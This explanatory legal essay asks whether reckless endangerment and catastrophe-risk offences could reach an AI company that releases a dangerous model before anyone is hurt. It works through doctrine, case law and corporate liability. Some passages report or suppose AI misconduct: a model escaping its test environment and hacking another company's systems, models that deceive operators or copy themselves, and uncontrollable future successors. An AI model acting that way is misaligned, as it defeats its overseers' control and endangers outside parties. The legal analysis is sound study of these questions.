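# Reckless endangerment and the release of dangerous AI models before anyone is harmed

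## Crimes of creating risk, and what releasing a model means

Reckless endangerment is the crime of taking a serious and unjustified risk with other people's safety. It is one of the endangerment offences, which a defendant commits by creating a specified danger, whether or not harm follows. Drunk driving is the most familiar example. A newer question is whether these offences, or new ones modelled on them, could apply to a company that puts a dangerous AI model to use, even if the model has not yet injured anyone.

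Suppose a company builds a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached, and tests it before launch. The tests show that the model can help a person with no biology training make a known pathogen. The safety staff record this in a report, the executives read it, and the company releases the model anyway, with safeguards its own engineers consider weak. A week later, nobody has been harmed. A prosecutor obtains the test report and wants to know whether the company has already committed a crime.

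Recent disclosures show that a developer can learn of a danger well before any victim does. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article by Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, recounts that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported in February 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In June 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had met that threshold. Anthropic, a rival developer, kept a model called Mythos from the public in April 2026 because of its skill at hacking. These disclosures are not evidence of a crime.

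Ramakrishnan's subject is tort, the civil law of compensation, which he expects to govern most AI risks until legislatures write fuller regulation. Tort liability penalises a risk after it has caused harm. The prosecutor in the story has no harm to point to, so has to look to the criminal law.

### Result crimes, attempts and endangerment

A man who shoots at bottles on his garden wall, with a public footpath behind it, may be guilty of manslaughter if a bullet kills a walker. Manslaughter is a result crime, meaning that it requires a specified harm, here a death, however badly he behaved. Reckless homicide statutes in the American states also require a death. *Attempt, Reckless Homicide, and Design* (2007) gives their most common formula as causing a death while consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

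If the man aims at the walker and misses, he has attempted murder. An attempt requires purpose but not injury. The American Law Institute published the *Model Penal Code* in 1962, and many US states have copied parts of it. Under the code, a person acts purposely towards a result when it is his "conscious object" to bring it about.

Suppose instead that he aims only at the bottles, knowing that people use the path, and hits nobody. Most people would still want the law to stop such conduct, even though he didn't want to kill anyone. Endangerment offences cover it. They require a risk and some fault in creating it.

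In *Criminalizing Endangerment*, the legal philosopher R. A. Duff points out that the man who aimed at the walker has failed if he misses, while the man who merely took a chance may be relieved. Duff calls the first wrong an attack, which shows hostility towards the victim. The second is endangerment, which shows indifference, a failure to care properly about a side effect of one's actions.

The company in the story is on the second side of this line, because it wants customers and would be glad if nobody ever used its model to make a pathogen. The prosecutor therefore has little use for the law of attempts, and cannot charge manslaughter until somebody dies. That leaves endangerment, which the two main common-law systems treat differently. Duff notes that the Model Penal Code contains a general offence of reckless endangerment, covering any conduct that risks serious physical injury, while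 English law punishes only the particular forms of endangerment that Parliament or the courts have singled out. Neither system has a general offence of endangering property, although endangering it by fire or explosion can be a crime. This gap matters for AI because a model that excels at breaking into computers threatens data and money more directly than people's bodies.

There are two types of endangerment offence, and driving law includes both. Reckless driving is a concrete endangerment offence, which means the prosecution has to prove that the driving was dangerous on that occasion, given the speed, the road, the weather and the traffic. Driving over a fixed alcohol limit is an abstract endangerment offence. The legislature has banned it because it is usually dangerous, so the prosecution only has to prove that the person drove and was over the limit. The driver is guilty even if they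 tolerate alcohol well and the road was empty.

A New Jersey Courts jury charge illustrates the concrete design in a more serious setting. The jury must find that the defendant acted recklessly and created a risk of widespread injury or damage, which includes serious bodily injury to five or more people. The jury does not have to find that anyone was hurt.

What a prosecutor must prove against an AI developer depends on whether the offence is concrete or abstract. Under a concrete offence, the prosecutor would have to prove that the particular model, given its safeguards and users, put people in real danger, and the trial would depend largely on conflicting expert testimony. An abstract offence might forbid releasing any model that scores above a set level on a test of biological skill, or releasing one without a licence. This would be easy to prove, but courts would convict some developers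 whose models endangered nobody.

### What recklessness requires

Most of the general offences a prosecutor might use depend on recklessness. The usual American definition, in section 2.02(2)(c) of the Model Penal Code, has several parts, and the prosecution must prove all of them.

The defendant must *consciously disregard* the risk, meaning that he is aware of it and goes ahead anyway. Someone who should have noticed a risk but did not is at most negligent, which is not enough for many crimes. A person who is practically certain that harm will follow acts knowingly, and the Code accepts knowledge wherever recklessness would be enough.

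The risk must be *substantial*, but the Code attaches no percentage to the word. A commentary on Hawaii's penal code, which follows the Model Penal Code here, concedes that it is impossible to specify precisely which risks a defendant may not ignore. The hard case for AI is a small chance of an enormous disaster, where a jury would have to decide how far the size of the disaster makes up for its low probability.

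The risk must also be *unjustifiable*. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Reporter, the scholar who led the drafting of the Model Penal Code, who explained that the drafters added this requirement because a person may create even a substantial risk without being reckless when he seeks to serve a proper purpose, as a surgeon does. An AI company would make the same argument. It would say that people developing vaccines can learn about a pathogen from the same model a terrorist uses, and ask the jury to weigh that benefit against the risk.

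Finally, disregarding the risk must be a *gross deviation* from how a law-abiding person would behave in the defendant's situation, given the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances he knew about. A developer would probably answer that its competitors release similar models with similar safeguards. The prosecutor could cite Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back as at least some evidence that a careful company can do otherwise.

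A company's own testing bears most directly on the awareness element. A damning internal report is close to ideal proof that the executives who read it knew of the risk, while a company that never ran the test may look merely negligent. Ramakrishnan worries that tort liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A crime of recklessness could do the same, perhaps more strongly, because awareness is part of the offence. Deliberate ignorance gives only limited protection, though. Where an offence requires knowledge of an existing fact, the Code counts awareness of a high probability that the fact exists as knowledge, unless the defendant actually believed it did not. Prosecutors can also argue that a company avoided a test because it suspected the result.

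### How a company becomes guilty

All these definitions refer to what a person is aware of, and a company has no mind. The Model Penal Code's definition of "person" includes corporations where relevant, but a court still needs a rule for deciding whose acts and thoughts count as the company's.

American federal courts hold corporations criminally liable under *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"). The Supreme Court adopted the doctrine for crimes in 1909, in a case against a New York railroad whose assistant traffic manager had arranged illegal rebates for favoured shippers. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a practitioners' guide to criminal liability for generative AI, explains that a corporation is liable for a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the corporation's benefit, even if the employee is not senior. A product manager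 who launches a model is doing her job and hopes to make the company money, so this test would rarely prevent a prosecution. But reckless endangerment is a matter of state law, and states can require more. For most of its offences, the Code holds a corporation liable only if the board or a high managerial agent committed, authorised or recklessly tolerated the crime.

England started with a much narrower rule and has changed it quickly. Under the older common-law test, prosecutors had to show that someone who was the company's "directing mind and will" had the guilty mind. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions* traces this test to a 1972 report of a case against the Tesco supermarket chain. A 2018 case against Barclays confirmed that even a director does not automatically qualify. The test worked tolerably against firms with one or two directors but badly against large companies,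 where many people share decisions. A government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025) gives this unfairness to small firms as one reason for reform.

From 26 December 2023, UK law made a company guilty of a listed economic crime, such as fraud or bribery, if a senior manager committed it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of his authority. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, repealed that provision and extended the rule to every offence under the law of any part of the United Kingdom. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to run them. The head of model deployment at an AI laboratory would very likely meet that definition.

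The new rule is strict in some respects. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026), a law firm's note of 20 July, stresses that a good compliance programme is no defence and that the crime need not benefit the company, though it must under the American federal rule. Foreign companies can also be liable. The exception for events abroad applies only if all the criminal conduct took place outside the United Kingdom and the company would not have committed the offence had the conduct been its own. It is uncertain how courts will apply the rule. Osborne Clarke reports that prosecutors had not yet brought a case under the 2023 version.

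Section 250 makes a company guilty of an offence only when a senior manager has committed it, with whatever state of mind the offence requires. England has no general crime of reckless endangerment, so the difficulty there is now finding an offence that applies, rather than attributing it to the company. English law also has failure-to-prevent offences, which make a company guilty when someone acting for it commits a specified crime and the company cannot show that it took reasonable precautions. The main existing ones cover bribery, tax evasion and fraud, none of which resembles releasing a dangerous model.

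In practice, courts punish a company with a fine, since they cannot imprison it. Individuals guilty of the same offence face their own sentences.

### Three ways of putting a model to use

A developer can release a model in several ways, which differ considerably in what the developer can do afterwards. An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

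In a hosted release, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls and lets customers send requests over the internet. Just Security emphasizes that a developer hosting its own model retains control over the model's behavior and can monitor how people use it. The developer can add a filter, close an account or withdraw the model, but it cannot take back a dangerous answer that a user has already saved.

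In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the numbers that make up a model, called its weights. Anyone can then download them, run the model privately and train it further, including to remove its safeguards. The developer can't see this happening, and deleting its own copy from the internet doesn't remove the copies on other people's machines.

Internal deployment means running a model inside the company, for research, coding or testing, without offering it to the public. In theory this gives the developer the most control, because it can stop the run, but in July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An endangerment offence that requires danger to other people, rather than sale or publication, could in principle apply to a model that no customer has used.

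These differences affect when the crime can occur as well as the size of the risk. Under section 2.01 of the Model Penal Code, a failure to act is criminal only if the offence itself covers omissions or some other law imposes a duty to act. A developer that hosts a model keeps acting every day that it serves customers. If it learns of a grave danger in the third month and carries on, its recklessness can begin then, and carrying on is harder to excuse because the model is easy to switch off. With open weights, the main act is publication. If the developer discovers the danger afterwards, its later inaction is probably only an omission, so a prosecutor would have to show what it knew on the day it published. But because the developer knew it could not undo a mistake after publication, a jury has a reason to expect more care beforehand.

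### Prosecutions so far

Just Security's guide discusses no prosecution of an AI developer for a release that injured nobody. It surveys doctrine and leading cases, so it could have missed a local charge. But every precedent it uses to assess a maker's or owner's own recklessness arose from a death.

In the best-known case, Indiana charged the Ford Motor Company with reckless homicide after three people died in a fuel-tank fire in a Ford Pinto. Prosecutors argued that executives knew of the design flaw and put savings first, but the jury acquitted Ford. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company that operated the car and charged the backup driver instead. The guide's example of recklessness that led to a conviction is Marjorie Knoller, a California dog owner whose dogs killed a neighbour after repeated warnings and about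 30 earlier incidents.

A prosecutor bringing an endangerment charge would not have to prove a death, but would still have to prove recklessness, which is where the case against Ford failed. The guide suggests, by analogy with Knoller, that a developer might face charges if it received repeated, credible warnings that people were using its model for specific and imminent serious harm, and refused to adopt feasible, widely recognised safeguards. Short of that, it rates the risk of prosecution for developers as "currently likely low". It also cites an August 2025 speech about digital assets in which the acting head of the US Justice Department's criminal division said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". That speech does not bind state prosecutors, who would bring any reckless endangerment charge.

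## The Model Penal Code's reckless endangerment offence applied to a model release

The prosecutor in the story about the pathogen model would probably begin with section 211.2 of the *Model Penal Code*. Under that section, a person commits a misdemeanor if he "recklessly engages in conduct" that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". It also requires the court to presume recklessness and danger when someone knowingly points a firearm at or towards another person, even if he believed the gun was empty.

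The drafters meant the offence to be general. Moriarty's *Dumb and Dumber* (2010), a law review article on people who recklessly help others to be reckless, describes the earlier law as a set of separate bans on particular dangers, such as reckless driving or abandoning a refrigerator where a child could get trapped in it. The Code instead offered a single prohibition, which its explanatory notes summarise as reckless endangerment "by any means", and nothing in the wording of the offence excludes software.

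State legislatures then edited the text. Pennsylvania's *Recklessly endangering another person*, section 2705 of its criminal code, repeats the Code's first sentence almost word for word and omits the sentence about guns. New York split the offence in two. The lesser version, section 120.20 of the Penal Law, is a class A misdemeanor, according to the law firm 1-800-NY-NY-LAW. It requires a "substantial risk" that someone else will suffer a serious physical injury. The more serious version, section 120.25, requires "a grave risk of death to another person" and a "depraved indifference to human life". Open Casebook's *Involuntary Homicide Part I* lists it as a class D felony. Colorado's offence, which the law firm Shouse Law summarises as recklessly creating a substantial risk of serious bodily injury to another person, is close to New York's lesser one.

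The Code and Pennsylvania therefore address the size of the risk only in the definition of recklessness, which requires a "substantial" risk. New York and Colorado also include a minimum level of risk in their description of the conduct, so a prosecutor there must prove that the risk was large enough before the jury considers the defendant's state of mind.

New York's felony is unlikely to fit an AI company, so the realistic charge is the misdemeanor. Under the standard jury instruction, the New York Courts' *Reckless Endangerment in the First Degree* (2012), reckless conduct is not enough for the felony, however grave the risk of death was. The defendant must also have had an utter disregard for human life, to the point of not caring how the risk turned out. Even weak safeguards are evidence that a developer cared to some extent.

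### How many states have the offence

In 2010, Moriarty counted thirty states with a general reckless endangerment offence. The other twenty states, the District of Columbia and the federal government had none. Any of these legislatures could have changed its law since. Some of the twenty had narrower offences. Massachusetts had one limited to endangering children, and New Jersey's law on "Recklessly Endangering Another Person" covered only wrecking ships and selling adulterated sweets.

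California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, is on the list of states without a general reckless endangerment offence. Unless the legislature has since created one, a San Francisco prosecutor would need a narrower statute. A prosecutor in Pennsylvania or New York could argue that a model available there endangered people there, but the company would probably first contest the state's jurisdiction.

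Penalties for reckless endangerment are low, and Moriarty found that a maximum of about one year in prison was by far the most common. The Code's drafters chose a low penalty deliberately, even though it fit poorly with their own theory. They thought it was often a matter of luck whether a dangerous act hurt anyone, and for most intentional crimes they punished a failed attempt as severely as a success. For recklessness, they deferred to public opinion, which gives great weight to actual injury. Under the Code, a person who recklessly kills therefore commits a second-degree felony, while a person who takes the same risk and kills nobody commits a misdemeanor. The grade is also the same whether the person endangers one passenger or a whole city.

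### Whether the danger must be real

At about 2:30 one morning in June 1976, Mary Trowbridge came out of her house in Spring Mount, Pennsylvania, to argue with two police officers who had been having trouble with her dogs. She fetched her son's BB gun from inside and pointed it at them from her driveway. The officers took cover and drew their weapons. After about half a minute, she went back indoors. A jury convicted her of recklessly endangering the officers.

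In *Com. v. Trowbridge* (1978), the Superior Court of Pennsylvania reversed a reckless endangerment conviction involving an empty BB gun. The court held that the defendant must create danger, not just make people believe they are in danger, so the prosecution has to show an "actual present ability to inflict harm". It relied partly on the fact that the legislature had copied the Code's first sentence but dropped the second, which would have let a jury convict someone for pointing an unloaded gun.

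The court allowed for an exception. An empty gun can create real danger through other people's reactions, for instance if someone points it at the driver of a full car travelling at fifty miles an hour and causes panic. This leaves some room for a case about AI, where physical danger usually depends on another person's actions.

In 1982, a man running from the police in Queens pointed a loaded pistol at the windshield of a patrol car about 20 feet away and pulled the trigger. It did not fire because it had gone off a few minutes earlier when he dropped it, and the spent casing had jammed in the chamber. In *People v. Davis* (1988), New York's leading case, the New York Court of Appeals held by four votes to three that he had not committed first-degree reckless endangerment. The majority reasoned that the offence depends on the risk a person creates, and the jammed gun created none. It contrasted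 this with attempt, which depends on intent and can therefore cover a crime that turns out to be impossible. The court later applied the same defence to the lesser, second-degree offence, according to the New York Criminal Lawyer Blog's *A Criminal Defense to Reckless Endangerment*.

Judge Bellacosa, dissenting in *People v. Davis*, objected that the majority had judged the risk at "a flash-frozen moment in eternity". He argued that the man could have squeezed the trigger again, or knocked the casing loose with his palm. In his view, the danger lasted throughout the chase, and the jam was luck that should not have helped the man. The majority replied that the record contained no evidence for this, and that a court must judge the risk at the time of the incident.

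The two states disagree about misfires. The Pennsylvania judges in Trowbridge's case cited with approval a 1977 decision that upheld a conviction where the defendant pulled the trigger and a live cartridge failed to go off. That decision is hard to reconcile with *Davis*, because a faulty cartridge seems no more dangerous than a jammed one.

An AI model's safeguards are comparable to the jam in *Davis*. Suppose a model can produce instructions for making a pathogen, a filter blocks every request for them, and the company's own engineers expected the filter to fail. If the filter holds for the whole period covered by the charge, the company can cite *Davis* and argue that it put nobody at risk, whatever its engineers expected. The prosecutor would reply with Bellacosa's argument that a user needed only one more attempt.

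The New York Court of Appeals also cited an earlier case in which a man unknowingly hired an undercover police officer to commit arson. The endangerment charge failed because the fire could never have happened. A developer could also argue that if only safety researchers extracted dangerous answers from its model, nobody was in danger from those answers.

These defences depend on how many facts a court treats as settled when it measures the risk. If it treated every fact about the bullets and bystanders as settled, each shot would be certain either to hit someone or to miss, and there would be no risk to measure. The majority in *Davis* treated the hidden state of the gun as settled but did not ask whether the shot would have hit the officers. A court in an AI case would have to make similar choices. It could treat the model's abilities and the strength of its safeguards as settled, and the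 behaviour of users as uncertain. That seems the more sensible line because it keeps the company responsible for what it built and tested, but no precedent requires it.

The New York Court of Appeals limited *Davis* somewhat in *People v. Chrysler* (1995). It rejected the argument that the defendant has to fire the weapon, and noted that it can be enough for the weapon to be capable of firing. By analogy, a prosecutor would not need a user who had obtained a working recipe, as long as experts could show that ordinary users could get one.

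Pennsylvania still requires real danger. Judge Murray (2025) repeated the "actual present ability" test in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Scott Murray* on 30 December 2025. The defendant was a Philadelphia man whose gun had gone off in his bedroom, sending a bullet through the wall into the neighbouring apartment's kitchen. The court overturned his conviction because the prosecution had not shown that he knew of a risk and chose to take it. He had told detectives that the gun went off by accident when he picked it up off his bed.

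### Whose danger, how soon, and of what injury

The statutes protect "another person", but a prosecutor does not have to identify a particular person. In *People v Byrd* (2010), a New York court explained that a defendant need not have aimed at anyone, because bullets ricochet and people move. Judge Murray described the Pennsylvania cases as covering danger to specific individuals or to the public at large. In one of them, the court upheld the conviction of a woman who fired a warning shot into the air outside her Philadelphia home.

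However, someone has to be within range. In 2013, a New York appeals court reversed the conviction of a defendant who had fired up to five shots from a street corner, because the prosecution offered no evidence that anyone was in or near the line of fire, according to the New York Appellate Digest's *Evidence Insufficient to Support Reckless Endangerment in the First Degree* (2013). Pennsylvania judges likewise threw out a conviction for firing a single shot into a wooded hillside.

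It is less clear whom a model endangers. If it can help someone spread a contagious disease, almost anyone could become a victim, so the prosecutor would have little trouble showing that people were at risk. She would have more trouble with the attackers, because she would need evidence that people able and willing to attempt an attack could use the model. A dangerous recipe that only careful scientists can read resembles the shot into the hillside. Whether the attacker's own decision relieves the developer of responsibility is a separate question for the law on supplying products.

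Section 211.2 sets no time limit for the threatened harm. The drafters used the word "imminent" in the preceding section, which makes it an assault to put someone in fear of imminent serious injury by physical menace, but left it out of the endangerment offence. The old refrigerator laws also suggest that a danger can exist for weeks before it harms anyone. But Pennsylvania's "present ability" test and the focus in *Davis* on the time of the incident both support requiring a danger that already exists. A model that can already guide a novice through making a pathogen probably meets these tests, even if the work would take six months, but a model that would become dangerous only after further training or in combination with some future invention probably does not.

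The injury must be physical and serious. The *Model Penal Code* defines serious bodily injury as injury that creates a substantial risk of death, or causes serious permanent disfigurement or a lasting loss of the function of a limb or organ. Severe illness can qualify, because the Code counts illness as bodily injury. Damage to data, computers or money does not, so in a hacking case the prosecutor would have to connect the break-in to physical harm, for example by showing that the model could shut down hospital life support.

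### The trouble with "may place"

The Code's phrase "places or may place" seems to allow punishment for more than actual danger, since "may place" would be redundant if it covered only people whom the defendant actually endangered. But in Trowbridge's case, the Superior Court of Pennsylvania quoted the whole phrase and then used only the words "which places" when it listed what the prosecution must prove. The court did not explain what "may place" adds.

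The criminal-law scholar Robinson (2003) argues in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness* that a criminal code has two jobs. It must state in advance which conduct it forbids, and it must give courts a way to decide afterwards whether a particular offender deserves punishment. For crimes of risk, the first job requires the code to describe the forbidden risks in terms of their probability, their severity and the benefits of taking them. The second requires courts to examine what the defendant knew and how badly he behaved. In Robinson's view, the Model Penal Code does only the second job, because it defines a reckless state of mind with some care but never defines a prohibited risk.

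This matters when a defendant is wrong about the facts. Robinson reads the Code as making guilt depend on a person's state of mind, so that it hardly matters whether he really created a forbidden risk. He argues that most state legislatures think results matter, and would logically want to punish someone less if the danger was imaginary, but copied the Code's language without noticing the philosophy behind it. "May place" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean an objective possibility of danger, as when someone shoots towards a house that might or might not have people in it, or it could mean danger as the defendant imagined it. On the second reading, Trowbridge would have been guilty if she had wrongly believed that her son's BB gun was loaded and deadly.

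AI developers can easily misjudge a model's abilities, since they often have to estimate them from indirect tests. Suppose that a company's evaluation indicates that its model can guide a novice through making a working pathogen, the executives release it, and scientists later discover that the model's recipe fails at an essential step. On the belief-based reading, the executives have committed the offence, because they thought they were risking lives and released the model anyway. A court following *Trowbridge* or *Davis* would acquit them.

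The Cambridge legal scholar Stark has proposed an intermediate requirement. He argues that a defendant is normally reckless only if he *reasonably* believes that he is exposing others to a risk, and that this requirement matters most for endangerment offences. On this test, an executive who trusted a careful but mistaken evaluation that the model was dangerous could still be reckless, but one who had merely come to believe his own marketing about the model's power could not. The proposal deals only with the defendant's state of mind, so prosecutors in states that require actual danger would still have to prove it.

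Robinson's other complaint is that the public learns very little from verdicts under such laws. If a jury acquits a developer, other companies cannot tell whether the release was acceptable or whether the developer's executives did not understand their own test results. A conviction would be nearly as hard to interpret. Engineers deciding whether to release the next model need to know what level of capability, with what safeguards, is too dangerous, and they cannot learn that from a verdict on somebody's state of mind.

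### A small chance of many deaths

The AI harms that people fear most tend to be improbable but very large, while reckless endangerment cases mostly involve a few people and a fairly high chance of injury. A worked example shows the difference. Its figures are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates for a real model.

Suppose that releasing a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and that a man firing a gun near a footpath creates a 1 in 100 chance of killing one walker. Multiplying each probability by the number killed gives 0.1 expected deaths for the release and 0.01 for the shot. The release causes ten times as many expected deaths, but it is a hundred times less likely to kill anyone.

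The difference is even larger when measured by individual risk. If 10 million people are equally exposed to the attack, each has a 1 in 100 million chance of dying in it, compared with the walker's 1 in 100.

| Measure | Model release | Gunshot | Wording that favours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 0.1 | 0.01 | The "nature and degree" of the risk, in the definition of recklessness |
| Chance that anyone dies | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | "Substantial risk" or "grave risk", in New York and Colorado |
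| Chance that a given person dies | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 | "Another person", if a court reads it as one particular individual |

New York's wording is the least favourable to a prosecutor here. Its felony concerns a grave risk "of death to another person", which fixes the severity of the harm at one death, so the possibility of more deaths does not make the risk graver. Only the probability can make it grave, and 1 in 10,000 does not sound grave. New York's misdemeanor and Colorado's offence have the same structure, with serious injury in place of death.

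The Code's conduct element requires only "danger", without specifying how great it must be. The size of the risk matters under the definition of recklessness, which requires the jury to consider the risk's "nature and degree" as well as the defendant's purpose. The possibility of a thousand deaths is plainly part of a risk's nature. Robinson describes a sliding scale in the law, where a less probable injury must be more serious for the risk to be criminal. That reasoning favours measuring risk by expected deaths. New York's definition of recklessness also refers to nature and degree, but prosecutors there must prove substantial or grave risk as a separate element.

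The Code's wording also helps the prosecution because recklessness attaches to each element of an offence, and here the element is danger. It is enough that the company disregarded a substantial chance of putting people in danger, even if the chance of deaths was not substantial. Suppose that the 1 in 10,000 figure is made up of a 1 in 100 chance that users can defeat the safeguards and, if they can, a 1 in 100 chance of an attack. If the safeguards are weak, the release was as likely to kill someone as the gunshot was, and an attack would kill a thousand times as many people. The prosecutor could argue that "may place" covers staking people's lives on those safeguards. In a state that requires real danger, the case would depend on whether the safeguards were in fact weak.

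Expected deaths alone cannot determine whether conduct is reckless. A manufacturer that sells a million cars can be confident that some people will die in them, so its expected deaths far exceed those of the man with the gun, yet nobody thinks selling cars is reckless endangerment. The difference is justification. In Robinson's example, a builder may use dynamite to clear the ground for a hospital, but an explosives club may not use it for fun. The AI company would compare itself with the builder, a comparison the man with the gun could not make.

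The estimates are also unreliable. If the true chance of the attack is 1 in 100,000, the two acts have equal expected deaths, and no expert can reliably distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000 for an event that has never happened. Because a jury has to be sure beyond reasonable doubt, a prosecution for the release would probably fail in New York and would be uncertain under the Code, while a prosecution for the gunshot would be fairly ordinary.

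### Hosted models, open weights and internal tests

A company that hosts its model keeps records of users' requests and the model's answers, and these would probably become the central evidence. The danger would look real if the records showed that several users had obtained most of a dangerous procedure. But if every request for one had failed, the company would have a version of the jammed-gun defence.

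When a company hosts its model, its awareness of the risk becomes easier to prove over time. Judge Murray cites an earlier Pennsylvania case in which police had warned a horse's owner about the danger of letting it wander onto the road. She failed to keep it in, and a motorist collided with it. The court held that she was reckless because she had received the warning and carried on. A company is in a similar position if it receives credible reports that users are defeating its filter and keeps the service running unchanged. The court's reasoning about the owner's state of mind does not depend on the collision.

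An open-weight release considerably weakens the jammed-gun defence, because users can themselves remove whatever stops the model from causing harm. Bellacosa's dissent therefore fits this situation better than the majority opinion does. A court might not need to choose between the two, since experts could show that the model was capable of causing harm on the day the company published it. That would resemble the test in *Chrysler*, which is whether a gun was capable of firing.

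Because nobody can recall the copies, the risk also accumulates. If the chance of a fatal attack is assumed to be 1 in 10,000 each year, it is close to 1 in 1,000 over ten years. A prosecutor could fairly ask the jury to consider the whole period. The company would object that counting future users and techniques stretches "present ability" too far. It would also point out that the prosecution has no logs and cannot say who is running the model. In that respect the release resembles selling a gun to an unknown buyer, which is not obviously the same as firing into a crowd.

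Whether an internal test endangers others depends on whether anyone outside the experiment was in danger. A model running on an isolated machine, with no laboratory equipment and no internet connection, is like the shot into the hillside. If the isolation fails, the test is more like the bullet that went through the bedroom wall. There was little doubt that the bullet endangered anyone in the neighbour's kitchen, but the prosecution lost because it could not prove that the gun's owner had been aware of a risk and ignored it. A developer that sincerely believed its test environment was secure would make the same defence. That defence gets weaker with each escape that becomes public, and weaker still for a company whose own model has escaped before.

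The physical injury requirement is a larger obstacle for tests than for releases. A model that escapes a test environment will usually reach other computers first, and the prosecutor would have to show how it could then have hurt someone. The developer also has a strong claim to justification, because testing is how companies discover that a model is dangerous. That claim would be weaker if the developer had skipped cheap precautions that would not have affected the results.

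### Dangers that have not killed anyone yet

Some people who believe that AI could cause human extinction have asked whether existing law already forbids companies to build it. Reckless endangerment is an obvious candidate because the offence covers danger to "another person", which presumably includes everybody. One argument made in 2026 is that such a case would be possible but very difficult, because American courts are reluctant to speculate about what might kill people. On this account, courts mainly stop people from repeating conduct that has killed before, or similar conduct, so a lawyer would have to argue that AI is similar enough. Suggested comparisons include shoddy work on a bridge and failing to control a dangerous animal.

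The drafters of section 211.2 wrote the offence specifically to avoid relying on a list of known dangers. Under the text, a prosecutor does not have to show that a defendant's conduct resembles driving, shooting or anything else, or that anyone has ever died in the same way. A person who endangered his neighbours by an entirely new method could be guilty the first time he used it.

The argument is stronger as a description of how trials work. Courts interpret criminal statutes strictly against the prosecution, as the judges in Trowbridge's case pointed out, and a jury must find that the danger was real and that the defendant knew about it. Both are easy to prove when a man fires a loaded gun towards a crowd, because everyone knows what a loaded gun does. When the danger is unfamiliar, the prosecutor can't rely on common knowledge to prove either, and the defendant can call respected experts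 who think the danger is imaginary.

The Philadelphia gun case shows that judges can demand evidence even about how old technology behaves. The prosecution asked the court to accept, as common sense, that a gun almost never goes off by itself. Judge Murray refused to allow that inference without evidence, such as a test firing or a witness who understood firearms.

For a model that can help someone make a pathogen, prosecutors could present something like the test firing of a gun. Evaluators can give the model to volunteers without scientific training, compare their progress with that of a group without it, and testify about the difference. Deaths that earlier chatbots contributed to would be less useful, since a suicide after long conversations with one chatbot is little evidence of whether another model can assist with a biological weapon.

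There is no equivalent test for extinction. Evaluators can check whether a model deceives its operators or tries to copy itself, but linking such behaviour to the death of everyone requires predictions about future systems, and well-informed people disagree enormously about those predictions. A prosecutor in Pennsylvania would have to prove that the particular model had a present ability to cause the harm. If her case is that the model's successors will be uncontrollable, then on her own theory the danger does not exist yet.

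## Offences of risking a catastrophe

The *Model Penal Code* has a separate provision, section 220.2, for dangers to a whole city rather than to one person. It makes causing a catastrophe a felony and recklessly creating a risk of one a misdemeanor. The misdemeanor does not require anyone to be hurt, and it concerns disasters on the scale that people fear from AI. But a person commits it only by using a dangerous means, and the section's examples include explosives and poison gas.

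### The list of dangerous means

Pennsylvania adopted the provision in 1972 as section 3302 of its Crimes Code. The current text (FindLaw, 2025) keeps the Model Penal Code's list of means: explosion, fire, flood, avalanche, the collapse of a building, and the release of poison gas or radioactive material. It also covers any "other harmful or destructive force or substance" and "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage". A person commits the offence if he recklessly creates a risk of catastrophe "in the employment of" one of these means.

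New Jersey also started from the Model Penal Code, on which the New Jersey Criminal Law Revision Commission based its *Study Draft Part II Definition of Specific Crimes* (1970), but the legislature changed the structure. In section 2C:17-2 of the New Jersey Revised Statutes, *Causing or risking widespread injury or damage* (2024), the list of means is part of the offence of deliberately causing an explosion, a flood or something similar. The offence of recklessly creating a risk, the subject of the jury charge described earlier, has no such list and covers any method of creating the risk, whether or not harm follows. Widespread damage includes damage to several homes or to one well-occupied building.

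The prosecutor in the story about the pathogen model would therefore have an easier case in New Jersey. She would have to prove that the release created a real risk of serious injury to at least five people, and that the company consciously disregarded that risk. Unlike in Pennsylvania, she would not have to argue about whether software is a "substance". Pennsylvania's courts have interpreted the Code's list in some detail.

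### How large the danger must be

Gerald Hughes worked at an ink factory in Philadelphia that banned smoking around lactol, a highly flammable solvent. In June 1973 he put down an open bucket of it, checked that nobody was watching, and tried to light a cigarette. He dropped the match into the bucket, then kicked off his burning shoes in different directions. The fire burned for four hours, killed two firefighters, injured 42 other people and forced families out of 51 homes (Judge Wieand, *Com. v. Simkins*, 1982).

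In *Commonwealth v. Hughes*, Justice Nix (1976), writing for the Pennsylvania Supreme Court, held that section 3302 covered this conduct. He treated "catastrophe" as another term for widespread injury or damage, and said the forbidden risk is one that exposes society to "an extraordinary disaster". The court also rejected an argument that the section was unconstitutionally vague, as it later noted (Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, 1978).

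In Wieand's own case, the appeal court reversed a jury's conviction of Richard Simkins for risking a catastrophe. Firefighters who put out a fire in his rented house had found a 55-gallon drum of acetone in the basement, less than ten feet from an oil heater, with paper towels stuffed into its opening. The court reversed the conviction because the prosecution's own expert said the danger extended only to Simkins and the house, and the nearest other building was 102 feet away. The judges also thought Simkins had been careless rather than reckless.

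A model that helps someone spread a contagious disease would clearly be dangerous enough for an offence of risking a catastrophe, but a chatbot that encourages one user to hurt himself would not, however badly its developer behaved.

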